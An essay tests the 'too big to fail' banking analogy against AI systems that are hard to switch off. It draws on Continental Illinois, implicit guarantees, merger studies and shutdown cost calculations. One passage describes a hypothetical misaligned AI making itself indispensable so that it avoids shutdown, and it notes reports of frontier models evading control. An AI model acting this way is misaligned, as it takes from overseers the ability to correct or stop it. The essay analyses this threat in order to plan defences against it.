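# Where the Too-Big-to-Fail Banking Analogy Breaks Down for Entrenched AI

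## Too big to fail, and AI systems that are hard to switch off

An institution is "too big to fail" when its disorderly failure would do so much damage that people expect the government to prevent it. The phrase comes from American banking policy, and writers on artificial intelligence have borrowed it for entrenched AI systems, meaning systems that so much depends on that switching them off would be very damaging. They worry most about such a system when it is also misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. People would then have strong reasons both to remove the system and to leave it running, roughly the position governments have been in with reckless banks.

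### Why a sound bank can fail

Banks borrow for short periods and lend for long ones, which economists call maturity transformation. A depositor can ask for her money back at any time, while the business loan it funded may run for years. Diamond (2007) points out in *Banks and Liquidity Creation* that a bank cannot sell such loans quickly at a high price. Maturity transformation normally works well because only savers who need their money withdraw it (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2022).

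Suppose a bank holds $100 of deposits, keeps $10 in cash and has lent out the other $90. If savers want $10 back this week, the bank can pay them. If they all want their money at once, the bank has to sell its loans quickly and might get only $60 for them. It then has $70 to meet $100 of claims, and the savers at the back of the queue get nothing. So a saver who expects the others to leave their money in the bank should do the same, but one who expects a run should try to withdraw first, even if she knows that every loan on the bank's books is good.

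Diamond and Dybvig (2000), in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, a reprint of their 1983 model, set this reasoning out formally. The same deposit contract has more than one equilibrium, an outcome in which nobody gains by changing course alone. One equilibrium is a run, so fear of failure can cause failure. Bernanke (2010), then chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, told the official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis that a run can blur the distinction between an insolvent firm and one that is only short of cash. His example was August 2007, when the debt outstanding in one American short-term market fell by almost $200 billion. Lenders pulled back even from borrowers that probably held none of the bad mortgages.

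Governments insure deposits so that depositors have no reason to start a bank run. But the insurance has a limit, which was $100,000 in the United States in 1984. A bank that funds itself mainly with very large deposits and money-market loans is still vulnerable to a run.

### Continental Illinois, 1984

Continental Illinois, a Chicago bank, was the seventh-largest in the United States. In the mid-1970s its managers set out to make it one of the country's biggest commercial lenders, and they succeeded. *Continental Illinois and "Too Big to Fail"*, a history by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits, reports that the bank's business lending rose from about $5 billion in 1976 to more than $14 billion in 1981. About $1 billion of Continental's loans came from Penn Square, an Oklahoma bank that had lent recklessly to oil and gas explorers and failed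 in July 1982.

Continental was badly placed to survive that news. Illinois law kept it from opening branches, so it had few household savers and borrowed in the money markets instead, increasingly from abroad. Federal Reserve History's *Continental Illinois* reports that insured deposits made up only about 15 percent of the bank's liabilities when it was rescued.

The run on Continental began around 7 May 1984, with rumours of bankruptcy. When Reuters asked about the rumours, the bank called them "totally preposterous". The Comptroller of the Currency, the federal official who supervises national banks, took the unusual step of publicly denying that his office had sought help for Continental. Despite both denials, large depositors withdrew their money electronically, and Continental lost about 30 percent of its funding in ten days. The run continued even after sixteen other banks put together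 a $4.5 billion loan package.

On 17 May the FDIC and a group of commercial banks supplied $2 billion, and the Federal Reserve promised to meet any need for cash. The FDIC also promised to protect every depositor and general creditor, whatever the size of the claim. The regulators spent two months looking for a buyer and found none. In July the FDIC agreed to buy $4.5 billion of bad loans, put in $1 billion of capital and take 80 percent of the holding company. The FDIC eventually lost about $1.1 billion, some 3 percent of the bank's assets.

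The government kept Continental operating and protected its creditors from losses, but shareholders lost their investment, and top managers and directors lost their posts. For that reason, the R Street Institute, a think tank, describes the episode as a bailout of the bank's creditors, and the FDIC considers "too big to liquidate" a more accurate phrase than "too big to fail".

Regulators went so far partly because Continental held money for almost 2,300 other banks. The FDIC counted 66 with more than their entire equity capital in Continental and another 113 with between half and all of it. Staff of the House Banking Committee objected that the count overstated the danger because it ignored both the insured part of each deposit and whatever the banks would have recovered from Continental's assets. William Isaac, the FDIC's chairman, replied that the small banks would still probably have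 lost more than $1 billion, that a number would have failed, and that a liquidation would have frozen their money for a long time. Regulators also feared for several other large banks. Federal Reserve History reviews later studies of bank share prices, which found mixed and generally weak evidence that investors expected the trouble to spread. Nobody knows what a collapse would have done. Regulators had to act quickly on an estimate, and they judged the possible damage too severe to risk.

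The rescue became a doctrine at congressional hearings that autumn. Defending the regulators' actions, C. T. Conover, the Comptroller, conceded that they could not close any of the eleven largest banks and pay off only the insured depositors, because "we don't have a way right now". The Wall Street Journal reported that he had told Congress the government would not currently let any of the eleven fail. His admission that regulators lacked a method had become something close to a promise. Congressman Stewart McKinney concluded at the hearing, "We have a new kind of bank. It is called too big to fail."

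Regulators had rescued banks before the phrase "too big to fail" came into use. The FDIC lent $325 million to First Pennsylvania, a $9 billion bank, in 1980, and guaranteed all the depositors of another bank in 1982. Conover added an official, on-the-record statement about a group of banks whose names anyone could look up.

### The implicit guarantee

Later discussion tends to start from Bernanke's definition, under which a firm is too big to fail when its "size, complexity, interconnectedness, and critical functions" are such that its unexpected liquidation would severely harm the rest of the financial system and the economy. Size is only one of these four factors, and Kathleen Day, a Johns Hopkins University lecturer and author of a book on American financial crises, would drop it from the name. In Marketplace's *The history of too big to fail* (2023), she proposed "too essential to fail"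 because trouble at firms that handle credit and people's savings has a domino effect. On Bernanke's account, governments arrange a merger, lend money or inject capital because a disorderly failure would cost the economy far more, not because they want to help the firm's managers, owners or creditors.

Once lenders have seen this happen, they expect it to happen again. Their belief that the state will rescue a bank, though no law promises it, is called the implicit guarantee, and it reinforces itself. In an invented example, a large bank and a small bank run the same risks. Lenders think the government would rescue only the large one, so they charge the small bank 5 percent and the large bank 4.5 percent. On $100 billion of borrowing, the large bank saves $500 million a year, which it can use to undercut its rival, win customers and grow. As it grows, it gains more depositors, more trading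 partners and more businesses that rely on its credit, so its failure would do more harm. That makes a rescue more likely, which makes lenders more confident and the bank's borrowing cheaper still.

The same belief encourages the bank to take more risk. A lender who expects the state to cover her losses has little reason to study what the bank does with her money, or to demand a higher rate when it takes bigger risks. The bank keeps the gains and can hope for help with the losses. Economists call this moral hazard, which means taking more risk because someone else will bear the loss. Regulators may try to limit the risk, but Bernanke thought they would struggle to do so without pressure from creditors, even where the law gave them enough authority.

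His main examples were Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that guaranteed American home mortgages and packaged them into securities. They were nominally private, but lenders assumed the federal government would back their debts. They could therefore borrow cheaply, which let them together dominate several lines of business. Bernanke counted them among the prominent cases of excessive risk-taking before 2008. As government-sponsored enterprises, they had closer ties to the state than ordinary banks do, so they show the loop at its strongest.

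A government could announce that it will never rescue another bank, and the FDIC was trying something similar when Continental failed. In thirteen bank failures in 1983 and 1984, it paid uninsured creditors only a share of what they were owed, based on what it expected to recover, and it hoped to extend the method to banks of every size. Most of these failures came in March and April 1984, and the Continental rescue that May effectively ended the programme. Later, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York suggested "constructive ambiguity", under which no bank could be sure of help. William Seidman, Isaac's successor at the FDIC, wrote that regulators went along with the idea but that the markets knew better.

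Bernanke explains that few governments will accept devastating economic costs when a rescue would cost less. Even if one administration refused to step in, lenders would bet that the next one would. The rescues of 2008 and the protection of uninsured depositors in 2023 gave lenders little reason to think otherwise.

### Dependence on an AI system

An AI system can become hard to remove even when no lender is involved. An insurer might hand the first reading of its claims to an AI model. In the first year it could easily go back, because its claims staff are still there and remember the work. No one at the insurer decides to make the model irreplaceable, but five years later most of those staff have left, and the newer recruits have never assessed a claim without it. The firm's programmers have also written payment, fraud and reporting software that uses the model's output. Switching the model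 off would now stop those programs too, and the insurer would need months to train people to read the claims themselves.

In *Can't we just unplug it?*, Sourbut lists this kind of dependence as one of six properties that make a system hard to unplug, and he thinks enough of any one would be sufficient. A system may also gain power faster than people can react ("rapidity"), or people may fail to notice its power or its harmful ends until too late ("imperceptibility"). It may have no single point of failure ("robustness"), which is how engineers like to build any service that has to stay up. It may have weapons, hacking skills, propaganda or legal protection to use against an attempt to disable it ("defence"), or it may copy itself and spread ("expansionism").

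Sourbut uses the banking phrase when he discusses dependence. By "too big to fail", he writes, people usually mean "too big to be permitted to fail without substantial collateral damage". Other valuable things have come to depend on systems of this kind, which protects the systems in two ways. First, the damage makes removal less attractive to whoever is deciding. Second, each thing that would suffer belongs to somebody, who then has a reason to resist. In the insurer's case, these people could include policyholders waiting for payment, managers with targets to meet and the firms that sell the connected software. Sourbut thinks this second effect may matter more, because it raises the question of who "we" are in "can we just unplug it". People who disagree about how dangerous a system is will find it hard to agree on who should bear the losses from removing it.

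Sourbut traces dependence mainly to developers, who have a strong incentive to encourage it while they compete for market share. He expects the first real resistance to unplugging AI systems to come from this sort of collateral damage, and thinks emotional attachment to AI companions may matter as much as economic need. His argument rests on analogy and engineering practice, and the essay contains no measurements of dependence on any existing system. He also finds it hard to predict how far, or in what ways, AI systems will become foundational.

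"Too big to fail" is also used about rescuing AI companies, which is a separate issue from whether an AI system is hard to switch off. Common Dreams (2026), a progressive news outlet, reported that the former US Labor Secretary Robert Reich had described the chipmaker Nvidia as too big to fail, and that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted no taxpayer bailout of AI companies. They were talking about share prices and public money. A provider, the company that develops an AI model or offers it to users, could go bankrupt while its model kept running under a new owner, and a government might need to switch off a model whose provider was financially healthy.

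Writers on AI worry that a misaligned system might deliberately make people dependent on it. Sourbut notes that a system will often do better at an ongoing task if it prevents its operator from shutting it down, which gives it an incentive to avoid shutdown whatever the task. Making itself indispensable would be less risky than hiding or fighting back, because it would look like good service. The system would take on more work and do it well, encourage people to build other software around it, and let the alternatives decline. If its users later discovered its real aim, they would face the choice that regulators faced in May 1984, and might well choose the same way. It would take evidence to establish whether any existing system has such a motive.

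Three proposed differences between banks and AI systems affect how much we can learn about this danger from the banking record. First, the protection of banks grew out of the scattered incentives of many people and institutions, while a misaligned AI system would be a single actor seeking protection strategically, choosing actions that serve its goal and adjusting when others respond. Second, other institutions can take over the work of a bank that stops, but an entrenched AI system may have no replacement. Third, regulators have legal powers to take control of a failing bank and keep its essential work going, but no such powers over AI systems.

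## Setting out what is compared with what

Anyone who argues from banks to AI systems pairs parts of one with parts of the other, usually without writing the pairs down. The table below reconstructs the pairs the analogy needs. It assumes the case that worries writers on AI most, in which a system is both entrenched and misaligned.

| In banking | With an AI system | Where the pair fits and where it does not |
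|---|---|---|
| The bank | The AI system | People depend on both. A bank is a company that owes money and can go bankrupt. An AI system is software that a company runs, and it owes nobody anything. |
| Managers and shareholders | The provider | Both earn money while the business keeps running. A bank's managers choose its risks, but the provider did not intend a misaligned system's aims. |
| Depositors | Users | A sudden stop would hurt both. Depositors who leave can bring a bank down. Users who leave an AI system make it easier to switch off. |
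| Failure | Shutdown | Both interrupt work that other people rely on. A bank fails when its money runs out, but somebody has to shut an AI system down. |
| Rescue | Continued operation | Both put off the damage. A rescue takes a decision and usually public money. Continued operation takes neither. |

The comparison in the second row is weaker than it looks. Continental's top managers had chosen to chase growth, so replacing them in 1984 dealt with part of the problem. An AI provider's executives also choose some risks, such as how much testing to do before a release, but new executives would inherit the same model with the same aims.

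### Which differences count

Paul Bartha's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the general form of arguments by analogy. In this case, the argument is that many people depend on both banks and AI systems, and governments protected the banks, so people would plausibly protect an AI system. Bartha rejects testing such an argument by counting the similarities and subtracting the differences, because many of them have no bearing on the conclusion.

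Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, proposed a better test in 1966. She wrote analogies in two columns, like the table above, and separated the similarities across the rows from the causal relations down each column. In her view, an argument from analogy is acceptable only if a causal relation in the first column connects the known similarities to the feature one wants to infer. It fails if an essential part of that relation turns out to be missing from the second column. In her example, physicists had modelled heat conduction on fluid flow, and the theory of fluid flow depends on the fluid being conserved. Hesse held that the analogy was no longer acceptable once they discovered that heat is not conserved.

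Bartha thinks Hesse was on the right track but too strict, because she judged whether a difference was essential without asking what the analogy was for. Rectangles and boxes, for example, differ in many basic ways. Yet because the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, it is reasonable to guess that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. Bartha therefore starts from the particular conclusion and asks what connects it to the known similarities in the familiar case. He then asks whether any known difference would stop the same connection from holding in the new case. For banks and AI systems, a difference counts only if it affects the causal link on which the conclusion relies.

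One conclusion drawn from the analogy is that officials will hesitate to switch off a harmful AI system. Officials try to prevent a bank's failure when so many people depend on the bank that its failure would do great damage. Much of that damage spreads through unpaid debts, and an AI system has no debts, but this difference doesn't weaken the conclusion. An official who expects a shutdown to leave millions of insurance claims unprocessed has the same reason to hesitate as one who expects a bank failure to cost small banks their deposits.

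Now take a lesson that an official might draw from May 1984, when the Comptroller publicly denied seeking help for Continental: in a crisis, calm the public. That makes sense for a bank, because alarm can start a run. Alarm about an AI system would make users leave too, but every user who finds another way to do the work lowers the cost of switching the system off. Here the difference between depositors and users reverses the causal link, and the lesson fails. An official who followed it would keep people dependent on the system for longer. (A rush of users could overload the alternatives for a while, which is a reason to give the warning early.)

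A difference can also strengthen a conclusion. Bartha describes an argument that simple life might exist on Mars because microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes. Mars today is more like Antarctica than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago was, but the argument is stronger for ancient Mars because cold is bad for life. So anyone who finds a relevant difference between banks and AI systems also has to work out whether it weakens or strengthens the conclusion.

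This method leaves a good deal to judgement. *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme* objects that Bartha's criteria still rest on ambiguous terms such as "essential" and "critical". John Norton, another philosopher of science, doubts that any general formula can separate good analogies from bad ones, and thinks each depends on the facts of the case. Both objections are fair, and they are a reason to write out the causal link for each conclusion so that critics can check it against the record.

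### Three questions behind one phrase

People apply "too big to fail" to AI when asking whether the state should rescue an insolvent AI company, whether users could cope with losing a model they rely on, or whether anyone can stop a misaligned system. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others.

On 29 October 2026, two US House Democrats, Greg Casar and Maxine Waters, introduced a resolution against an AI bailout with eleven colleagues. The draft text, Casar (2026), would have no legal force. It opposes emergency loans, capital injections and debt guarantees, and calls for insolvent AI firms to "wind down or reorganize through ordinary bankruptcy processes". In November Senator Adam Schiff wrote that "No AI company is too big to fail" and planned his own resolution, according to Townhall's *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (2026). The campaigning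 AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* argues that a bailout has already begun, through tax credits and direct investment. Pressure for a larger one could come from outside the industry. Private credit funds are lending heavily to build data centres, and most of the money in such funds comes from institutions such as pension funds and insurers, according to Social Europe. Bernanke had warned in 2010 that simple declarations against future help "will not be credible on their own", a passage reproduced in beSpacific's *Fed Chairman Testifies on Causes of the Recent Financial and Economic Crisis*. This dispute is about who pays when investments go bad, and passing both resolutions would not make Congress any better able to switch off a model.

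Users can lose a model even while its provider prospers, because the provider might retire it in favour of a newer one or cut off a particular customer. For the insurer that reads its claims with AI, the practical problem is how quickly it can switch to something else. Leicht argues in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* that needing AI does not directly mean needing OpenAI, but he finds it hard to see how the rest of the industry would survive OpenAI's collapse, given its many deals and the effect on investors' confidence. Similarly, a firm can need OpenAI without needing any particular OpenAI model.

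The routine retirement of models does not show that a misaligned system would be easy to remove. A provider that retires a model has usually chosen the date and prepared a successor, and the old model does nothing to prevent the change. If the successor takes over all the work, users also remain as dependent as before.

Whether people can stop a misaligned system is a question of control, and depends on who may order a shutdown, whether the order would work, and whether the people giving it could accept the damage. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that unauthorised cyberattacks by frontier models have raised concerns about AI evading human control altogether. Schiff's sentence could be true of every AI company even if switching off some AI system would still do too much damage.

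### What happens if nobody acts

The last two rows of the table show a difference that matters for control. A bank in a run collapses unless the state or another lender steps in, whereas an AI system whose provider can pay its bills keeps running unless somebody stops it. Continental, for example, would have run out of money in 1984 without such help. The conclusions drawn from this difference are inferences, because no government has yet had to decide whether to stop an entrenched, misaligned system.

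A bank run gives officials a deadline. If they cannot agree before the bank runs out of cash, they have in effect let it fail, so even those who dislike rescues have to decide quickly. An entrenched AI system stays on while officials disagree, and they can commission another study or wait for clearer evidence as dependence on the system deepens. Failing to agree is then in effect a choice to leave it on.

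Bank rescues are also visible, because somebody has to sign the loan and defend it afterwards, as Conover had to before Congress in 1984. Leaving an AI system on may not require anyone to sign anything. The person who wants to shut it down has to make the case, and will get the blame for the disruption.

Opponents of bank bailouts can ask the government to do nothing. That policy is hard to stick to in a crisis, as Bernanke argued, but it would end the banks' protection. Doing nothing about an AI system, however, protects it, so this difference strengthens the worry about AI.

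Only a bank that is already failing differs from an entrenched AI system in that it collapses unless somebody intervenes. A reckless bank that can still pay its depositors carries on, as Continental Illinois did for years before its run. During those years the business worked, customers were content, and supervisors who wanted to stop it would have had to make a case that many would have disputed. People who suspect that a useful AI system is misaligned are in much the same position. For a misaligned system that still works well, the years before a bank run are a closer precedent than the rescue.

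### Two decision rules

The two defaults lead to different calculations. For a bank, the rule behind Bernanke's account of why governments step in is:

**Rescue the bank if a disorderly failure would cost more than the rescue.**

Officials deciding whether to rescue a bank should count the moral hazard created by the implicit guarantee against a rescue. The bank is already close to failing, so they argue mainly about how much damage its failure would do, as they did over Continental Illinois.

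The matching rule for an AI system is a construction modelled on the banking one, and does not come from Bernanke or any regulator:

**Keep the system running if shutting it down would cost more than the probability of serious harm multiplied by the size of that harm.**

The comparison includes a probability because the harm from leaving the system on may never happen. The losses from a shutdown are immediate and fairly easy to estimate, but people will disagree about how likely the future harm is.

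Suppose a country's insurers all use one AI system to process claims. The numbers are invented. Switching the system off would cost $40 billion in unpaid claims and emergency work. Investigators think there is a 5 percent chance that the system is misaligned in a way that would cause $500 billion of harm, which a shutdown now would prevent. The expected harm is 5 percent of $500 billion, or $25 billion. That is less than the $40 billion cost of a shutdown, so under the rule the insurers should leave the system on.

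Now suppose the insurers had earlier spent $3 billion on a fallback, keeping some staff in practice at reading claims and maintaining simpler software that does not use the suspect model. A shutdown would then cost only $10 billion. The investigators' estimates have not changed, but the insurers should now switch the system off, because $10 billion is less than $25 billion. Adding the $3 billion brings the total to $13 billion, which is still less. Wind-down planning for banks similarly tries to make failure cheap enough for officials to allow.

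The fallback also makes it easier to agree on a shutdown. Without it, a shutdown is worthwhile only if the probability of disaster exceeds 8 percent ($40 billion divided by $500 billion). With it, the threshold falls to 2 percent. Someone who puts the danger at 3 percent and someone who puts it at 7 percent would both leave the system on without the fallback and turn it off with one.

The calculation assumes that whoever decides counts everybody's losses. If the insurers would pay the whole $10 billion cost of a shutdown but suffer only a tenth of the harm, they would count only $2.5 billion of expected harm and keep the system running, even with the fallback ready. So Sourbut's question about who "we" are remains after the preparations are complete. If the possible harm is vast, such as a permanent loss of human control, even a tiny probability of it can outweigh any shutdown cost, and the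 decision then depends on a probability that nobody knows how to measure.

### When the provider runs out of money

An AI system does stop by default in one common situation, when its provider is insolvent and cannot pay for the computers it runs on. The provider has to pay for electricity, maintenance and often rent, and if it can't, the servers shut down unless someone else covers the bill. The AI system is then in the same position as a bank in a run. Users and the provider's business partners would have a strong reason to ask for public money. Leicht notes that OpenAI's deals create stakeholders with an interest in its survival, who might take their case to the government.

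If the model were misaligned, a government deciding whether to bail out the provider would also be deciding whether to shut the model down. Paying the provider's bills to protect the insurers would keep a misaligned model running. If the government refused, the model would be shut down for reasons unrelated to safety, perhaps before the insurers had a fallback.

Insolvency still can't be relied on to shut down an AI service. The House resolution would allow insolvent firms to reorganise, which can mean operating while they settle with creditors. Leicht expects much of a failed AI company's equipment and staff to be used elsewhere in the economy, and sees this as one reason a bailout may be unnecessary. A buyer could also take over the model, and would have good reason to keep it running if thousands of firms were still paying to use it.

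## Checking whether banks sought their protection

The first proposed difference rests partly on the claim that nobody planned the protection of banks. This is true in the sense that no single planner designed it, but some banks may still have tried to get it. In the 1990s, several American banks seem to have paid a great deal to reach a size that lenders thought safe.

### How protection can grow without a planner

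Managers have reasons unrelated to rescues for wanting a bigger bank. A chief executive can expect more pay and prestige from running one of the country's largest banks, so she may buy a rival even when the purchase does little for shareholders. Continental's managers were pursuing growth years before Conover's testimony.

Shareholders gain from cheap borrowing. *Still Too Big to Fail?* (Duffie, 2020) describes how, before 2008, lenders charged giant banks on average only about 10 basis points (a tenth of a percentage point) above a nearly riskless rate for one-year loans, although the largest banks were extremely indebted. Duffie and two co-authors estimated that this borrowing subsidy made up about 31 percent of the pre-crisis stock-market value of America's global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), which international regulators score as important enough to need extra capital and closer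 supervision. A shareholder who likes growth because it lowers the bank's interest bill adds to the bank's protection, even if she never thinks about a rescue.

Many creditors add to the banks' protection without looking closely, because they rely on credit ratings that already include the expected rescue. Brewer and Jagtiani (2011), in *How Much Did Banks Pay to Become Too-Big-to-Fail*, quote a 1999 document in which the rating agency Moody's called it "very likely" that governments in developed markets would go on supporting their largest financial institutions. They also cite a study of banks in 21 industrialised countries, in which size and market share raised the largest banks' ratings by several notches. A pension fund that bought a bank's bonds because of the rating was relying on state support without having to judge whether it would come.

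Officials step in because they fear a collapse, and their record looks more improvised than planned. The investment bank Bear Stearns, with $395 billion of assets in late 2007, got government support the next year, but Lehman Brothers, with $691 billion, did not. The think tank American Action Forum's testimony to Congress, *Examining the GAO Report on Expectations of Government Support* (2014), describes the history of federal help as erratic and unpredictable, with beneficiaries that were large and small, financial and non-financial.

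The managers, shareholders, creditors and officials did not need to agree on anything to keep the implicit guarantee going. Each group's ordinary behaviour made the others' more likely, through a loop of cheap borrowing and growth. The claim that protection emerged from scattered incentives is therefore correct but incomplete, because once lenders were known to favour banks above a certain size, a bank's board could also aim for that size.

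### What buyers paid to pass $100 billion

A bank just below the protected size should be willing to pay extra for an acquisition that takes it above that size. Brewer and Jagtiani tested this on 406 mergers between publicly traded American banks from 1991 to 2004. For each merger they measured the premium, the amount by which the buyer's offer exceeded the target's market price shortly before the announcement. No official list of protected banks existed, so they set the threshold themselves, at $100 billion of assets. Eight deals crossed it, including Wells Fargo's purchase of First Interstate and Chemical Bank's merger with Manufacturers Hanover.

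The table gives their averages. The last column is the sum of the two banks' share-price movements from the day before the announcement to the day after, excluding market-wide movements.

| Type of merger | Deals | Average premium | Combined share-price reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the merged bank past $100 billion | 8 | 36% | +5.6% |
| Buyer was already past it, target was not | 30 | 23% | −0.4% |
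| Both banks were already past it | 6 | 15% | +1.7% |
| Merged bank stays below it | the rest | 29% | +0.4% |

The pattern fits the idea that buyers wanted too-big-to-fail status. Buyers that already had it paid less, and investors were unimpressed by their purchases. These averages can mislead, though, because the eight deals that crossed the threshold differed from the others in many ways. Their targets had $63 billion of assets on average, against $3 billion in the mergers that stayed below it. Brewer and Jagtiani therefore used a regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. They controlled for the riskiness and growth of both banks, their relative size, how the buyer paid, and whether they had headquarters in the same state.

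The extra premium for crossing the $100 billion line was large and statistically strong in dollars. But bigger targets attract bigger dollar premiums, so the percentage results are a better test, and they are much weaker. Crossing the line added about 19 percentage points to the premium, which was significant only by the loosest conventional standard. When Brewer and Jagtiani drew the line at the eleven largest banks instead, the effect shrank to 3 points and could easily have been chance. They had also tried lines at $150 billion and $200 billion before concluding that $100 billion was the one that mattered to the market. Choosing a threshold after trying several makes it easier to find an effect that isn't there.

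They estimate that the eight buyers paid between $15.3 billion and $23.8 billion for the status, in 2005 dollars, depending on the date used for the target's share price. The top figure is hard to believe because it slightly exceeds the entire premium in the eight deals, which would mean that the buyers paid nothing extra for branches, customers or cost savings. Buyers in mergers that stayed below the line still paid 29 percent above the market price, so they were clearly paying for something other than the status. The lower figure is about two-thirds of the total premium and more plausible, but it rests on the same eight deals.

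Brewer and Jagtiani argue that these sums understate what the status was worth. The sums include only what went to the target's shareholders, though the buyer's shareholders and both banks' creditors could also gain. They also leave out banks such as Citigroup and Bank of America that were already large enough to have the status when the study began. Both points are reasonable, but they concern the value of protection. The case that banks sought it depends on how much of the premium buyers paid for that protection.

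The premiums also reflect the interests of the managers negotiating the deals, who may mainly want a job even when their board wants protection. Premiums were much lower in mergers of equals, where two banks of similar size combine, and in deals that crossed the line this reduction more than cancelled the 19 points. Brewer and Jagtiani cite an earlier study of such mergers, which found that the target's chief executive may accept a lower price for shareholders in exchange for a share of power in the merged bank.

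### Separating protection from ordinary gains of scale

A larger bank can close duplicate branches, spread the cost of its computer systems over more customers and charge more where it has fewer rivals. Any of these would justify a higher price for a target. The merger study's $100 billion threshold adds another possible explanation because, as Brewer and Jagtiani acknowledge, it also roughly separated national banks from regional ones. A buyer that paid extra to cross it may have wanted a national business.

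Some evidence supports the rival explanation. *Efficiency and Market Power Gains in Bank Megamergers* (Devos, Krishnamurthy and Narayanan, 2016) used published financial forecasts to infer how analysts expected each merger to change a bank's costs and prices. The average megamerger came with improvements in cost efficiency, although these were limited to mergers that took the buyer into new markets. The study on which Brewer and Jagtiani modelled theirs found little sign that buyers in the 1980s sought a bigger public subsidy, and concluded that most mergers then aimed to diversify earnings.

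Bond prices help a little, because bondholders receive fixed payments and no share of higher profits, so they care mainly about whether the bank will repay them. *Gains in bank mergers* (Penas and Unal, 2004) found that the bonds of merging American banks did unusually well in the months before and around the announcement. Across mergers, the gain came mainly from diversification and reaching too-big-to-fail status, and less from cost savings and similar benefits. After merging, medium-sized buyers could borrow at significantly lower rates, but rates hardly changed for small buyers or for those that already held at least 2 percent of the industry's assets. Gains from diversification alone would not obviously stop at that size, so the pattern suggests that bondholders expected the merged bank to be rescued if it got into trouble. But medium-sized banks may also have the most to gain from spreading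 their loans over new regions, and bond prices can't fully separate the two explanations.

Conover's testimony in 1984 offers a cleaner test, because no bank became larger that day, so economies of scale can't explain the changes in share prices that followed. O'Hara and Shaw (1990), in *Deposit Insurance and Wealth Effects*, compared the share prices of banks that investors believed to be among the protected eleven with those of other banks. The protected banks gained 1.3 percent on average, after adjusting for market movements, and the largest and riskiest gained most. The median bank outside the group lost 0.22 percent, and those just below the cut-off did worst.

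Investors also reacted to the wrong list. Conover's remarks left it unclear whether he meant the eleven largest nationally chartered banks or the eleven largest banks of any kind, and O'Hara and Shaw found that share prices followed the list the Wall Street Journal had suggested. A newspaper's reading of an official's remark thus changed the value of several companies, which illustrates how protection can arise without anyone designing it.

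The 1984 result isolates the value of being protected, but it can't show that any bank sought protection, because the banks had done nothing that day to earn it. The mergers were deliberate and expensive, but they had several possible motives. Together, the results make it likely that some boards saw protection as part of what they were buying, though how much they paid for it is much less certain.

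A board that buys a rival so that its bank will be treated as too big to fail is acting strategically, but it is far from planning the whole system of protection. The board could make its bank big enough to cross the threshold for protection, but lenders, newspapers and officials had set that threshold between them, and any of them could move it. Lehman was far larger than Bear Stearns, yet only Bear Stearns was rescued.

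### How banks can become protected together

Even a small bank can gain protection if enough others get into trouble at the same time. Viral Acharya and Tanju Yorulmazer described this problem in 2007 as "too many to fail". When one bank fails, healthy banks can buy it, so the authorities can let it fail. When many fail together, too few healthy buyers are left, and a rescue becomes the cheaper choice. Each bank therefore has a reason to hold the same kinds of loans as its rivals, so that if it fails, others fail at the same time. In their model, small banks have a stronger incentive to do this than large ones, since a large bank may expect help even when it fails alone.

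In *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, Farhi and Tirole (2012) reach a similar result by examining how banks borrow. Their argument depends on help that officials cannot target at a single bank. For example, if a central bank cuts interest rates to keep banks afloat, every borrower benefits, including the ones that took the most risk.

Suppose a country has ten equal banks. Each can borrow long-term, which is safe, or short-term, which adds $200 million a year to its profits. In one year out of ten, the market for short-term borrowing freezes. The owners of a bank that borrowed short-term then lose $3 billion, unless the central bank cuts interest rates sharply, which lets the bank refinance without loss.

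1. A bank that expects no help compares $200 million of extra profit with an average loss of $300 million a year (a tenth of $3 billion). It chooses long-term borrowing.
2. The central bank compares damages. Each failed bank would cost the economy $5 billion, while a sharp rate cut would cost $30 billion in other harm, however many banks it saved. It would let one bank fail, but would cut rates to save seven, because seven failures would cost $35 billion.
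3. If seven banks borrow short, all of them can therefore count on help, and the risky choice becomes $200 million a year of free profit.
4. The three careful banks now earn less than their rivals and gain nothing from their caution, so they switch as well.

If all ten banks borrow long, none wants to be the first to borrow short, because it would face a freeze alone, and if all ten borrow short, none wants to return to borrowing long. The example has two equilibria, like the bank run in Diamond and Dybvig's model, and the banks can move from the safe one to the dangerous one without meeting or asking the government for anything. Economists call such choices strategic complements, meaning that each bank gains more from a choice when others make it too. In the working-paper version, Farhi and Tirole attribute the effect to the fact that the benefit of a rescue grows with how much banks have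 borrowed, while most of its cost is fixed.

The example is simpler than real banking, but Farhi and Tirole describe similar behaviour before 2007. Large commercial banks had promised emergency cash to separate investment vehicles they had set up, partly to exploit gaps in the capital rules. The vehicles had almost no capital of their own and had to renew their borrowing, on average, in less than a month. The model explains why many banks could end up with the same weakness at once, but it doesn't show whether their managers were counting on a rescue or simply copying a profitable business.

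These models describe a case between protection that nobody sought and protection that somebody planned. Every bank in the example acts deliberately and may understand that it is safer as part of a group. But the protection belongs to the group, and no single bank could have created it or could end it by changing its own behaviour.

### Charging for protection

The source of the protection affects what a government can do about it. If banks grow because size makes borrowing cheaper, a government can charge them for being large. It doesn't need to prove that a bank wanted to be rescued, because the charge works whether the advantage is accidental or deliberate.

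The main charge of this kind is the G-SIB capital surcharge. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its shareholders and absorbs losses before any creditor loses money. The surcharge requires a G-SIB to have more capital than an ordinary bank. Under the international standard, the extra amount starts at 1 percent of the bank's assets, with riskier assets counting for more, and rises in steps with the bank's importance score. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, lists the surcharge among the reforms the G20 endorsed after the 2008 crisis, alongside closer supervision and better ways to wind banks down.

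Suppose the hope of a rescue leads lenders to charge a G-SIB 0.1 percentage points less. The bank then saves $100 million a year on $100 billion of borrowing. A surcharge of 2 percent on $100 billion of risk-weighted assets requires it to replace $2 billion of debt with shareholders' money. If shareholders expect a return of 10 percent and lenders 5 percent, the replacement costs the bank 5 percent of $2 billion, or $100 million a year, which cancels the saving. These figures are invented, and the real cost would probably be lower, because a bank with more capital is safer and its investors may accept a smaller return.

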